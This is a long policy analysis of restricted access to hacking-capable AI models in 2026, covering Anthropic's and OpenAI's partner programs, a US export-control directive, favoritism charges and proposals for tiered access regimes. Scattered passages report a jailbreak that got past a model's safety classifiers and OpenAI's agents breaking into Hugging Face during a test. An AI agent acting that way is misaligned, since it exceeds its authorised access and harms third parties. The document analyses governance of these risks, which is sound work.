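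The request is persuasive because the framework is separate from the hacking tests, which most need to stay secret. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that companies might game the benchmarks to escape regulation. Knowing the questions would make that easier. The order already classifies the tests, and publishing how a company applies, how long a review takes and who makes the decision would reveal none of the questions.

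Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the administration built the process without any legislation or legal authority. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House said in its defence that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that some tests could involve classified information.

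On 30 October, the government formally refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The records include the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of advice to the president and between officials.

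The national security ground protects only information that the government has properly classified, but in August a White House official had implied to reporters that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or may be treating parts of it as classified. A court could settle the point, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November, when the framework was still unpublished.

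The legal basis is equally unclear. The government identified the record covering it as a 24 May draft of the June order, which contains a discussion with Justice Department lawyers about the order's legal authority, but withheld that draft too. Officials may not need much authority for the review, since the order only invites companies to take part. They would need a firmer legal basis to forbid a company to serve a particular customer, and the only clear example of that so far is the Commerce Department's use of export controls.

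### Allies and Britain's testers

The directive hurt foreign users most, including friendly ones. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had announced an expansion of Project Glasswing that included foreign organisations. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American, and in September its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to US organisations. A flaw in software used by a European power company can also affect American firms that use the same product, so excluding foreign defenders makes Americans somewhat less safe too.

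The directive also conflicted with the administration's own trade policy. In July 2025 Trump had set up a program to sell allies complete packages of American AI, from computer chips to models, and to speed up the export licences (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues that the episode will make it harder to sell American AI to governments that already want to depend less on US companies. A government that considered running its hospitals or tax office on Claude would now have to plan for Washington cutting off access within hours.

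That danger is real, but buyers had few alternatives in 2026. At the G7 summit in June, there was much talk of "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies, but according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), foreign leaders knew they couldn't ignore the world's leading models. The August leaks didn't settle whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and in October the law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) still treated access for non-US organisations as an open question.

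Britain had a particular stake because its AI Security Institute often examines models before release. Anthropic had worked with the institute on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. At some point US officials asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this decision, according to a Reuters summary in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

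The Telegraph's account is the only one, and spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. It is unclear when officials made the request, why they made it, or whether the companies complied. A government might reasonably want to be the first to examine a model with military uses, and sharing the model with a second body gives thieves another place to steal it from. But Britain is a close intelligence ally with one of the most experienced testing teams in the world, and excluding it would have deprived American officials of an independent check on their own conclusions. That may be why they changed their minds.

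### What a government can add

The case for some government role is strong even if the June directive was a mistake. When Anthropic alone chose the Glasswing partners, it decided which banks, software firms and countries could repair their systems first. It had good technical reasons for many of its choices, but nobody outside the company could overrule it. An elected government can be held responsible for such decisions in ways that a company can't. The government also has intelligence about which foreign groups are preparing attacks and which targets they prefer.

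A government can also help organisations that a developer has little reason to choose. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Few of these organisations would have met Glasswing's test of code whose failure could be catastrophic. They would need staff as well as access to benefit.

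Some of the companies accept that the government should have a role. In its statement attacking the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that the government's involvement was "super important" but that it had to balance safety against broad access.

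Defenders of the administration could add that it had to act quickly with the powers it had. There is no comprehensive federal AI law, and Congress would have taken months at best to pass one. If officials sincerely believed that Fable 5 gave foreign hackers something close to Mythos, waiting would have been irresponsible, and a mistaken ban lasting a few weeks would have done only moderate harm compared with a serious attack.

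Events in July both helped and hurt this case. A week after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which included GPT-5.6 Sol. The break-in confirmed that officials were right to worry about the capability. But it came from a test that OpenAI ran itself, so the government's checks on OpenAI's customers didn't prevent it, and longer checks wouldn't have either.

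### How good was the evidence?

The urgency argument depends on what officials knew about Fable 5, and outside experts thought they had very little evidence. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor and Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the security industry believed the action had a factual basis.

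Stamos's argument is strong because the directive did not restrict other models. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used GPT-5.5 instead, and the restriction would have burdened Anthropic's customers without protecting anyone. His claim about the whole industry is harder to assess, though the Associated Press also described the critics as a broad group of security experts.

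The argument would fail if the same jailbreak could also get Fable to produce new, working attacks, which the underlying model could write and the classifiers were designed to prevent. Anthropic denied that any reported method did this. It had an interest in denying it, but it also described the demonstration in some detail, while the government described nothing publicly. Officials could settle the matter by running the NSA's hacking tests on Fable 5 with the jailbreak and on GPT-5.5 without one, then publishing the difference, which would reveal neither the jailbreak nor the test questions.

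A ban based on nationality was a poor fit for the problem, because a method for defeating safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Such a ban leaves American criminals with access and cuts off millions of harmless foreigners along with the foreign criminals. Officials probably chose it because export controls, which work by nationality, were available.

Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports regulation but complained that it is hard to build anything around "a moving target". His complaint still applied in the autumn, when the White House signed its Accord with six companies after months of case-by-case control over access. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the Accord as a shift towards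 letting the industry police itself.

### Did officials single out Anthropic?

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months before the directive. Earlier in the year, after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that a judge found the blacklisting unlawful. In late June the Associated Press reported that the case was still in the federal courts.

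The tone of the June dispute added to the suspicion. The day after the directive, the investor David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). He later blamed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington by announcing what amounted to a cyber weapon, though he conceded there was "some truth" to the warning. Protect Democracy argues that this administration has used its regulatory power to make companies compete for favours and has retaliated against AI companies before.

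The two companies' treatment can be compared fairly directly.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| On the market when officials acted | Yes, for three days | No |
| Government's instrument | Binding export-control directive | Request |
| Customers during the restriction | None for two weeks, then more than 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners |
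| Length of the restriction | Two weeks for Mythos 5 in the US; longer for Fable 5 | 13 days |

Anthropic clearly got harsher treatment, but the first row offers an innocent explanation for much of it. Officials can quietly ask a company to delay a launch, but once a product is on sale and they believe it is dangerous, a request may seem too slow. OpenAI also negotiated with Lutnick knowing what had just happened to Anthropic, and had more reason to agree early than Anthropic had had.

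The origin of the complaint is also evidence against a simple vendetta. Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon had a stake in Anthropic's success and little to gain from a shutdown. People close to the administration regarded Bessent as more reasonable about Anthropic than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who openly disdained the company. In the spring, the White House was already preparing guidance that would let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the Pentagon's label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

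The public record doesn't rule out that political hostility affected officials' decisions to send a binding order instead of making a phone call, and to send it without technical reasons. One useful test would be to compare the customer lists that Anthropic and OpenAI submitted with the names officials cleared, and to check how long each company waited. The 28 withheld records on trusted partners should at least contain the cleared names. Protect Democracy is suing for these records, which could show that officials treated the two companies alike.

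## Are these arrangements unaccountable gatekeeping or favoritism?

Anthropic and OpenAI face much the same suspicion over how they choose customers as officials do over their choices. Critics make two charges that are easy to confuse.

A company that decides not to sell a model to everyone has to act as a gatekeeper. Its gatekeeping is *unaccountable* if it isn't bound by published criteria or outside review and doesn't have to explain refusals or hear appeals. *Favoritism* means treating similar applicants differently for reasons unrelated to risk. Risk includes the harm that an attack on the applicant would do, and the harm that could follow if the applicant misused the model or let thieves gain access to it.

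Either charge can be true without the other. A secret committee might choose the right firms, and a company could publish a rule that admits only firms it has ties to. Outsiders can check accountability by reading a program's documents, but to check for favoritism they would have to compare the organisations a company admitted with those it turned away.

Project Glasswing, in April 2026, failed nearly every part of the accountability test, since Anthropic published only a description of the kind of organisation it wanted. The Cyber Verification Program, which replaced Glasswing in October, does better because it lists the evidence applicants need and lets them reapply. The US government's clearance of some customers adds a second approval step but is not an outside review, since officials use unpublished criteria and don't hear complaints from applicants.

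Companies choose their customers all the time without explaining themselves, and a defender might say these arrangements are no different. That defence was weaker for some months in 2026, when a refused firm couldn't buy a model elsewhere that wrote attacks as well as Mythos Preview did, and its competitors could be repairing flaws that it couldn't find. The defence gets stronger as rival models catch up.

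### Large American firms came first

At least four of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners had invested in Anthropic or promised to. Amazon and Google had each invested billions of dollars by 2025, and in November of that year Microsoft announced it would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers. Amazon does so through its Bedrock service, with which it is trying to attract regulated customers such as banks and insurers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic Claude models get local inference in India via Amazon Bedrock*.

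These ties give Anthropic a motive for favoritism, but they don't show that it acted on that motive. Someone with no stake in Anthropic would almost certainly have chosen Microsoft, Google and Amazon too, because so much of the world runs on their software and computers. Anthropic also admitted Apple and the Linux Foundation, which have no known stake in it. Google and Microsoft used their access heavily, judging by Mosk's counts.

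JPMorganChase's inclusion is harder to explain. It was the only bank among the named partners, as American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* points out. Its software mostly serves the bank itself, so repairs to it protect JPMorganChase and its customers but few others. Anthropic could reply that trouble at a bank of that size would spread through the financial system, and that it needed at least one partner that mainly uses software. Both are good reasons to include a bank, but not to include only one. Other banks may have been among the 40 or so partners that Anthropic didn't name.

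CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security, so they could also advertise their early access to customers. Palo Alto Networks did have a use for the model. American Banker reported that on 13 May the company disclosed 26 vulnerabilities covering 75 separate defects, when it normally discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities a month. With the same access, its competitors outside the program would probably have found flaws in their own products too.

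The charge of favoritism depends on why some firms didn't get in. Oracle, SAP and Samsung also make software that many people rely on, and none was a launch partner. If Anthropic had refused one of them access for reasons unrelated to risk, that would support the charge. But outsiders can't tell whether any of them asked for access, or whether they were among the unnamed partners.

### India's complaint

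Anthropic drew its first partners from the US and the UK. Ten days after the launch, the Indian payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing for access to the model to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). One97's chief executive said that Anthropic had asked what the company would do with the model. That is a sensible question, but in April Anthropic had not published a rule for which answers would qualify an applicant.

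Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) reports that by the end of the month India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had confirmed that her government was talking to both Anthropic and the US administration. Nasscom, India's technology trade association, asked Anthropic to include Indian firms in Glasswing. According to The Tech Portal, an Indian technology news site, Nasscom reportedly argued in a letter that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide.

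Nasscom's argument follows from Anthropic's reasoning. If the program starts with whoever maintains widely used software, an Indian firm that maintains systems for dozens of foreign banks qualifies at least as well as a single bank in New York. One reply is that the firm's clients own the code, could join the program themselves, and have more authority to approve repairs, but few of those clients had access either.

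Indian organisations gained access in the expansion of 2 June, which followed meetings between Anthropic, Nasscom and the Indian technology ministry. Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* put their number in single digits. That is very few for a country of more than 1.4 billion people, but an even split of the roughly 150 new members across 15 countries would have given each only ten.

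The new members reportedly included CERT-In, which handles computer emergencies for the government, and the agency that protects power stations and other critical infrastructure. Reports conflict on whether the big IT services companies got access. According to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*, officials told the Economic Times that they were not on the list. A source in Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* said that some may have received limited access if they formed small teams of engineers and researchers already doing advanced AI work.

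The condition is reasonable, because these companies are very large and work inside their clients' systems. TCS, one of the largest, is giving ordinary Claude to 50,000 of its staff, and Infosys has set up a centre for Anthropic's products. If the officials were right, being a big customer did not get either company into the program, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic rewards business with access. However, some of that business may have come after June.

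Ten days after the expansion, the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In mid-July India was still seeking access, and *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, named American export restrictions as the main obstacle. CERT-In had set up a "war room" to hunt for flaws with other models, which offered roughly 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities by the government's estimate. It isn't clear whether CERT-In had lost the access reported in June or had never received it.

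An ordinary Indian company appears to have got access to Mythos 5.2 by applying. Data Ingenious Global, a Jaipur firm that runs an email platform, announced on 21 November that it had access, which Anthropic grants through its Cyber Verification Program. The Tech Portal notes that the company didn't give its tier or say what it had used the model for. If the announcement is accurate, the restriction to US organisations that applied to Mythos 5.1 in September had loosened by November.

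The charge of favoritism is partly fair for April and May. India's payment and power networks could easily meet the threshold of 100 million people affected that Anthropic later gave for most of its partners, but a purely British service couldn't, because fewer than 70 million people live in Britain. Britain's closer security ties with the US may explain the difference in treatment, and those ties are somewhat relevant to risk. Anthropic partly corrected the imbalance within eight weeks, and the US government caused the biggest setback after that.

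### Small firms and independent researchers

Smaller organisations complained that the firms with the largest security budgets got the best tool and free credits to run it, while community banks and independent researchers got neither.

Anthropic's main justification is that starting with widely used software protects the most people, and that even a community bank benefits when it installs its vendors' fixes. This is a good argument for the order in which Anthropic admitted organisations. But that approach doesn't protect software the bank wrote itself or bought from a small local supplier, because no Glasswing partner had much reason to examine it.

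A small group is also easier to secure. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance each year of letting outsiders get access to the model. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With 200, it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, but any similar figure gives the same pattern.

However, the calculation counts organisations, while thieves usually get in through one person's account or one supplier. A research firm with two employees may be safer than a bank that gives hundreds of people access to the model. The group that reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos did so through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic's later limits of 75 or 25 users per organisation address the risk from individual accounts more directly than favouring well-known organisations does.

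Some of the people left out accepted the restriction. Willison, an independent programmer with no access to Mythos Preview, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, so he checked Anthropic's claim that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a server running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found the fix in OpenBSD's public records, dated 25 March 2026, and traced the faulty code to lines that were about 27 years old.

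He also relied on people who had no reason to promote Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps run the Linux kernel project, said that AI-written security reports had gone from obviously wrong to good about a month earlier. Anthropic's comparison was more striking but harder to check. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 had produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

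Willison's evidence supports a temporary restriction. It is less relevant to who should be included, and he wished OpenAI had joined the project.

Both companies can also reply that access has widened through applications and that anyone can buy a guarded version. Even individuals can now apply at Anthropic, but other customers waited nearly five months for a Fable model that would look for flaws. That is a long wait when the head start over attackers may last a year or less. At OpenAI, access for individual researchers has narrowed since May, because the company now generally reserves relaxed safeguards on its best general model for organisations with Red approval.

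Favouring organisations has a rationale, since they can check their staff's backgrounds, keep logs and pay damages. But membership of an organisation is a crude measure of risk. A researcher who has reported flaws responsibly for ten years is probably safer than a new employee at a large company, yet OpenAI's rules generally admit the employee and exclude the researcher. The complaint therefore applies more to OpenAI's Red tier than to Anthropic's lowest tier.

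### What the partners could not tell anyone

If only a few organisations can search for flaws, everyone else depends on what they share. For about the first five weeks, Glasswing's terms restricted this sharing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, complained to Amodei that partners had signed a non-disclosure agreement covering the flaws they found. His letter, reproduced in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), gave the example of a large hospital or utility that uses Mythos to find a flaw but can't warn smaller organisations that run similar software.

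An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by teiss, a cybersecurity news site, disputed part of this, saying there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners had asked for the confidentiality protections that went into their agreements. According to Quartz (2026), the partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known.

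A hospital that never gets the warning is in the same position whether or not the confidentiality clause is in a separate agreement. Anthropic included the clause because its partners asked for it, and their fears were reasonable, since a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to thieves. But this means Anthropic wrote the terms around the wishes of organisations inside the program, which disadvantaged those outside it.

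The terms didn't stop vendors from repairing their own products. Mozilla released its repaired version of Firefox on 21 April, while the terms were still in force. They would have done harm mainly when a finding also affected other organisations, such as a weakness in banking software that a hundred smaller banks also use. Anthropic's defence of choosing JPMorganChase is weakest in such cases, because a large bank helps small ones only if it can tell them what it found. No public evidence shows how many warnings to other organisations the terms delayed.

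In May, Anthropic changed its position and generally allowed partners to say that they belonged to Glasswing and to share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that they could share with other companies, government authorities, the public and the press. Gizmodo relays a Wall Street Journal report that made Anthropic seem unsure of its rules.

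Gottheimer's office credited the change to his letter, released on 18 May. American Banker reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the change some days earlier, so the letter can't have been the only cause, though the company may have known that complaints were coming. Anthropic fixed the problem within six weeks because of outside criticism or its own second thoughts, not through a formal procedure. An excluded organisation would have had no such procedure to use. Gottheimer also urged OpenAI to let members of Trusted Access for Cyber share what they found, but didn't claim that its contracts forbade this.

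### Does restriction protect incumbents?

Competitors who agree to limit what they sell normally break antitrust law, so when Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down together, he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded a few days later, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency". By October the administration was describing the request as "moat-digging", according to the headline of *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). In business slang, a moat is a lasting barrier that keeps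 competitors out.

Ferguson objected to legal barriers that would fall on new AI developers. A developer that restricts access is limiting its own sales, which in the market for AI models mostly hurts the developer. A bank that can't get Mythos, for example, can apply to OpenAI. In August Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw the larger risks in chips, electricity and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

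The concern better fits the markets in which the customers compete, where access can give some companies an advantage even if nobody intends it. A security company inside the program can offer its clients work that a start-up outside it can't match. A large bank with early access can make itself safer than a small one and attract the small bank's depositors.

Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest in security tools. It sells Claude Security but doesn't yet let other companies build Mythos into products whose users can instruct the model themselves. It has a safety reason, since it can't vet its customers' customers, but the restriction also prevents start-ups from offering a Mythos-based agent that competes with Claude Security. OpenAI does let approved vendors build less restricted models into what they sell, which suggests that the safety problem is manageable, at least for the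 models OpenAI has offered them.

To show that these arrangements harm competition, a critic would need examples of rival vendors that lost business because Anthropic turned them down. Cooperation between the developers could make the problem worse. OpenAI's top lobbyist said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks. If the three shared a list of rejected applicants, a criminal would find it harder to try each company in turn, but one company's mistake could also shut an honest firm out of the whole market. There is no public evidence that they do.

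Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the waiver because "a small group of commercially aligned companies" would be writing the rules. Cohere is a smaller competitor, so he has his own interest in the matter. But his objection also applies to access decisions, which two companies largely made by themselves in the spring of 2026.

### Who should have the final say?

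Suppose the model refuses the hospital that wanted an agent to test its live server. The hospital knows whether it owns the server, how many patients depend on it and when an interruption would do the least harm. The developer knows what the model can do and how criminals have tried to misuse it. The people who would suffer if an attack got out of hand may have no connection to the hospital or the developer.

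In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) examines the dispute over authority between the *provider*, the company that supplies the model, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. One view, which Wang attributes to Amodei and to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is that the provider should have special authority because it sees dangerous capabilities first. For ordinary business decisions, Wang favours the view that authority belongs to the organisation that approves an action and answers for the result. He rates each arrangement on six criteria.

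| Criterion | Provider has final authority | Deployer has final authority |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever decides also bears the consequences | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| The decision takes account of local circumstances | Moderate | Strong |
| Control works across different vendors' software | Weak | Strong |
| Records show later what happened and who approved it | Moderate | Strong |
| Dangerous capabilities come to light early | Strong | Moderate |
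| Power stays dispersed | Weak | Strong |

The ratings are Wang's own judgments. He works for Ond Holdings and argues for a control system that attaches the approval and evidence to each action an agent takes. The third and fourth criteria describe what that system is designed to do, so its good score on them is unsurprising.

His everyday examples are more persuasive than the scores. An agent might send a confidential file to an outside law firm, change the settings of a payment system, or give a contractor temporary access during an emergency. The provider sees only the command, so it can't know whether the law firm is an approved recipient or who in the company can grant an exception.

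Wang accepts that providers often need strong authority over whether to release a model or let it use dangerous tools at all, which is the question that matters for two-tier access. The case for deployer authority is strongest once a model is in use and someone must decide on a particular action. An objector might say that companies vary too much in competence to be trusted with such decisions. Wang answers that providers can set minimum safeguards while each organisation adds its own rules.

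Anthropic's Red Team Access already looks roughly like this compromise, because Anthropic admits the organisation and the organisation approves each simulated attack. But if a hospital has no approval, the classifier overrides its judgment about its own server. Under Wang's division, the provider may be entitled to do that, since the request concerns access to a dangerous capability. The hospital should still be able to find out quickly how to get approval, which makes the lack of outside appeal harder to defend.

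But Wang's rule that whoever bears the consequences should decide has a gap. If an approved user attacks someone else's system, the victim bears most of the harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was both provider and deployer, and Hugging Face had no say. For misuse, the rule therefore implies that the decision should go to a body that also answers to possible victims, which in practice means a public body.

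The governments Wang surveys haven't filled this gap. The EU places separate duties on providers and deployers. Guidance from the US standards agency, Japan and Singapore is mostly for organisations that use AI, and Singapore's 2026 framework for agents calls for humans to remain accountable. Canada has a voluntary code for both developers and managers of AI systems. Wang reasonably takes this as support for shared responsibility. But these texts mostly concern who must supervise an AI system, and they offer little help in deciding, for example, whether a bank in Mumbai should get a hacking agent before one in New York.

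Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, wants Congress to act. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in October, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Amodei's position is closer to hers than Wang's label suggests. He has called for technical tests and audits, with power to block or reverse a release that fails them, and that power would also apply to Anthropic.

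Public authority doesn't guarantee accountability, though. The government's partner list in the summer of 2026 failed the same test as Glasswing in April. A public body can have a duty to explain its decisions that courts and legislatures can enforce, but the June order didn't create one.

### The missing facts about refusals

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applications it has received and refused. Totals alone would be of little use, because a high refusal rate might mean only that many criminals apply. A breakdown of refusals by country, organisation size and reason given would be more useful, as would the time each decision took.

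Testing for favoritism requires comparing similar applicants. Suppose a company admitted 80% of applicants that had invested in it or resold its models, and 40% of the rest. If the first group mostly made widely used software and the second mostly didn't, the gap might disappear once an auditor compared firms with equal reach and security. If the gap remained, the company would have to explain it. The comparison should also cover security vendors that compete with the company's own products.

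To judge accountability, outsiders would need to know whether rejected applicants learn why, how often a second application succeeds on the same evidence, and whether someone other than the original reviewer reviews the second application. Frequent reversals without new evidence would suggest that the first decisions were unreliable. Anthropic has said it expects to turn away some eligible applicants by mistake, so it may already have some idea how many.

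Developers have good reason not to name rejected applicants, since attackers could infer from a published refusal that a firm has weak security. But confidentiality does not justify withholding the total numbers of applications and refusals, or keeping an independent auditor from seeing the files. Publishing the names of admitted organisations is harder to justify because some partners fear becoming targets, though an auditor could check for commercial ties without making the names public.

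Even a complete file of applications would be of limited use in judging how Anthropic chose its partners in April 2026. Anthropic invited them, so most of the organisations left out never applied or received a refusal. The relevant record, if one exists, is the list of organisations that Anthropic considered and dropped before 7 April, with the reasons it gave at the time.

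## What could a formal two-tier regime take from these arrangements?

A law on access to powerful agents could build on the application forms, identity checks, lists of permitted uses and logs that OpenAI and Anthropic already use. A legislature could turn most of these into published rules that bind every developer. The companies have done much less for the people they refuse, or to regulate their own staff's use and set out when a restriction should end. Several outside proposals, and one American licensing program for a different danger, offer ways to fill those gaps.

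### Matching the tool to the defender

The reasoning behind Project Glasswing is older than Mythos. In 2025 researchers set out a detailed design for *differential access*, their term for shaping who gets AI with advanced hacking skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The developer first rates the model's skills in several areas on a scale from 0 (none) through 4 (a human expert) to 6 (a well-funded state). The model's overall rating is its highest in any area, so a model that rates 2 at analysing malware and 5 at finding flaws is a 5.

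The developer then picks one of three approaches. Under *promote access*, for low-risk skills, it makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with discounts or early releases. Under *manage access*, it vets customers and sets different limits on what each can do. A maker of operating systems might get the model with minimal safeguards. A start-up or independent researcher could use it to write a demonstration attack but not to plan a campaign against a named target, and everyone else would get the standard safeguards.

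*Deny by default* is for skills that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state. Only a few defenders get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. Even then, the developer should look for a way to help other defenders, because a total ban leaves them unprepared if a hostile state builds or steals a similar model.

The developer chooses among defenders by rating how much damage would follow if an organisation failed (its *criticality*) and how well it can use and guard the tool (its *maturity*). *Keystone defenders* rate high on both. The design's examples include Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco, and all six were among Glasswing's launch partners the following year, if the Linux Foundation counts as Linux. This is modest evidence that a rule written by outsiders would have picked many of the firms Anthropic picked.

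*Low-maturity critical actors*, such as many power and water companies, are very important but can't easily use the tool. *Force multipliers*, such as skilled independent researchers, can improve software that everybody uses, though they are not critical themselves.

One of the design's four worked schemes is for those researchers. Most customers would use a model whose filters block requests for working attack code. Researchers who pass identity checks could use the blocked skills if they verified their identity again each time and accepted detailed logging. The scheme might cover tens of thousands of people. Developers might fear lawsuits if a researcher misused the model, so governments could protect a developer from liability as long as it kept the agreed safeguards in place. Anthropic's Defense Access comes fairly close to this scheme, but OpenAI's Red tier does not, because individuals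 can't apply for it.

The main weakness of differential access is that the developer makes every choice, including which defenders count as critical, and a refused organisation has no remedy. The maturity test also favours organisations that can afford good security, and the designers warn of a wider gap between rich and poor defenders. But a law should borrow their suggestion that a third party could run the checks when an applicant competes with the developer.

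### Three tiers and a ceiling

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes taking these choices away from developers. Independent public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would assign AI systems to tiers, and an international standards body would publish the criteria.

Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited systems that anyone could download anonymously. Tier 2, for research and business, adds registration, identity checks and usage records as capability rises. Tier 3 contains frontier systems that only vetted organisations could use, with full logs and no way to download the model.

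Regulators would rate a system's capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the stakes in the field where people use it (*D*), and its purpose and safety record (*S*). Each rating points to a tier, and the highest one decides:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

A homework tutor that only answers questions could be in Tier 1. If its maker lets it run for days and start other agents, the added autonomy moves it towards Tier 3, even though its purpose is still education.

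Toh and Jain set a ceiling on capability, *C*<sub>max</sub>, above the tiers. They think nobody should build or deploy a system beyond it, because humans could no longer control that system. Below the ceiling, they limit how widely a developer may share a system. Their rule is *X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*), where *X* is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download). The limit *B* shrinks as capability, autonomy or stakes rise, grows as a system demonstrates its safety, and reaches zero at the ceiling.

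The access programs of 2026 only decide who may use a model that already exists, so they have no comparable ceiling. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model unless it has specified adequate safeguards, so its promise sets no fixed level at which work must stop.

MAIAM's main weakness is that its formulas give directions of change but no amounts. Toh and Jain take the ceiling from a companion framework and put no number on it, so two regulators could apply MAIAM faithfully and set very different limits. On a strict reading, MAIAM would also put Fable in Tier 3, because Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos. Millions of ordinary customers would then lose access to Fable unless regulators treated its classifiers as lowering its capability. MAIAM also gives users no way to appeal if regulators or developers turn them away.

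### A public register of decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who inside a company can stop a dangerous decision and who answers for approving it. It proposes a register of a developer's important decisions. Before the company acts, each entry records who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether the company could still stop or undo it. Somebody adds the outcome later.

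An independent supervisor reads the full entry. The public gets a summary with the name of the person responsible, the outcome, and whether anyone objected. It leaves out objectors' names so that junior staff can speak up safely. Each agent also gets an entry and has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless somebody renews it.

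The proposal covers a developer's own decisions, such as releasing a model, but a law could extend it to decisions about customers. This would help correct a bias toward refusing applicants, which arises because a reviewer who admits a criminal who then attacks a bank is named in a scandal, while hardly anyone hears about an honest hospital that was refused. The register would have to name the people who refuse customers as well as those who approve them, because naming only the approvers would push them to refuse more.

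Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the general problem to a surgeon keeping the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They want reviews to judge whether a decision was reasonable when it was made, whatever its outcome. For access decisions, the register would also have to record refusals.

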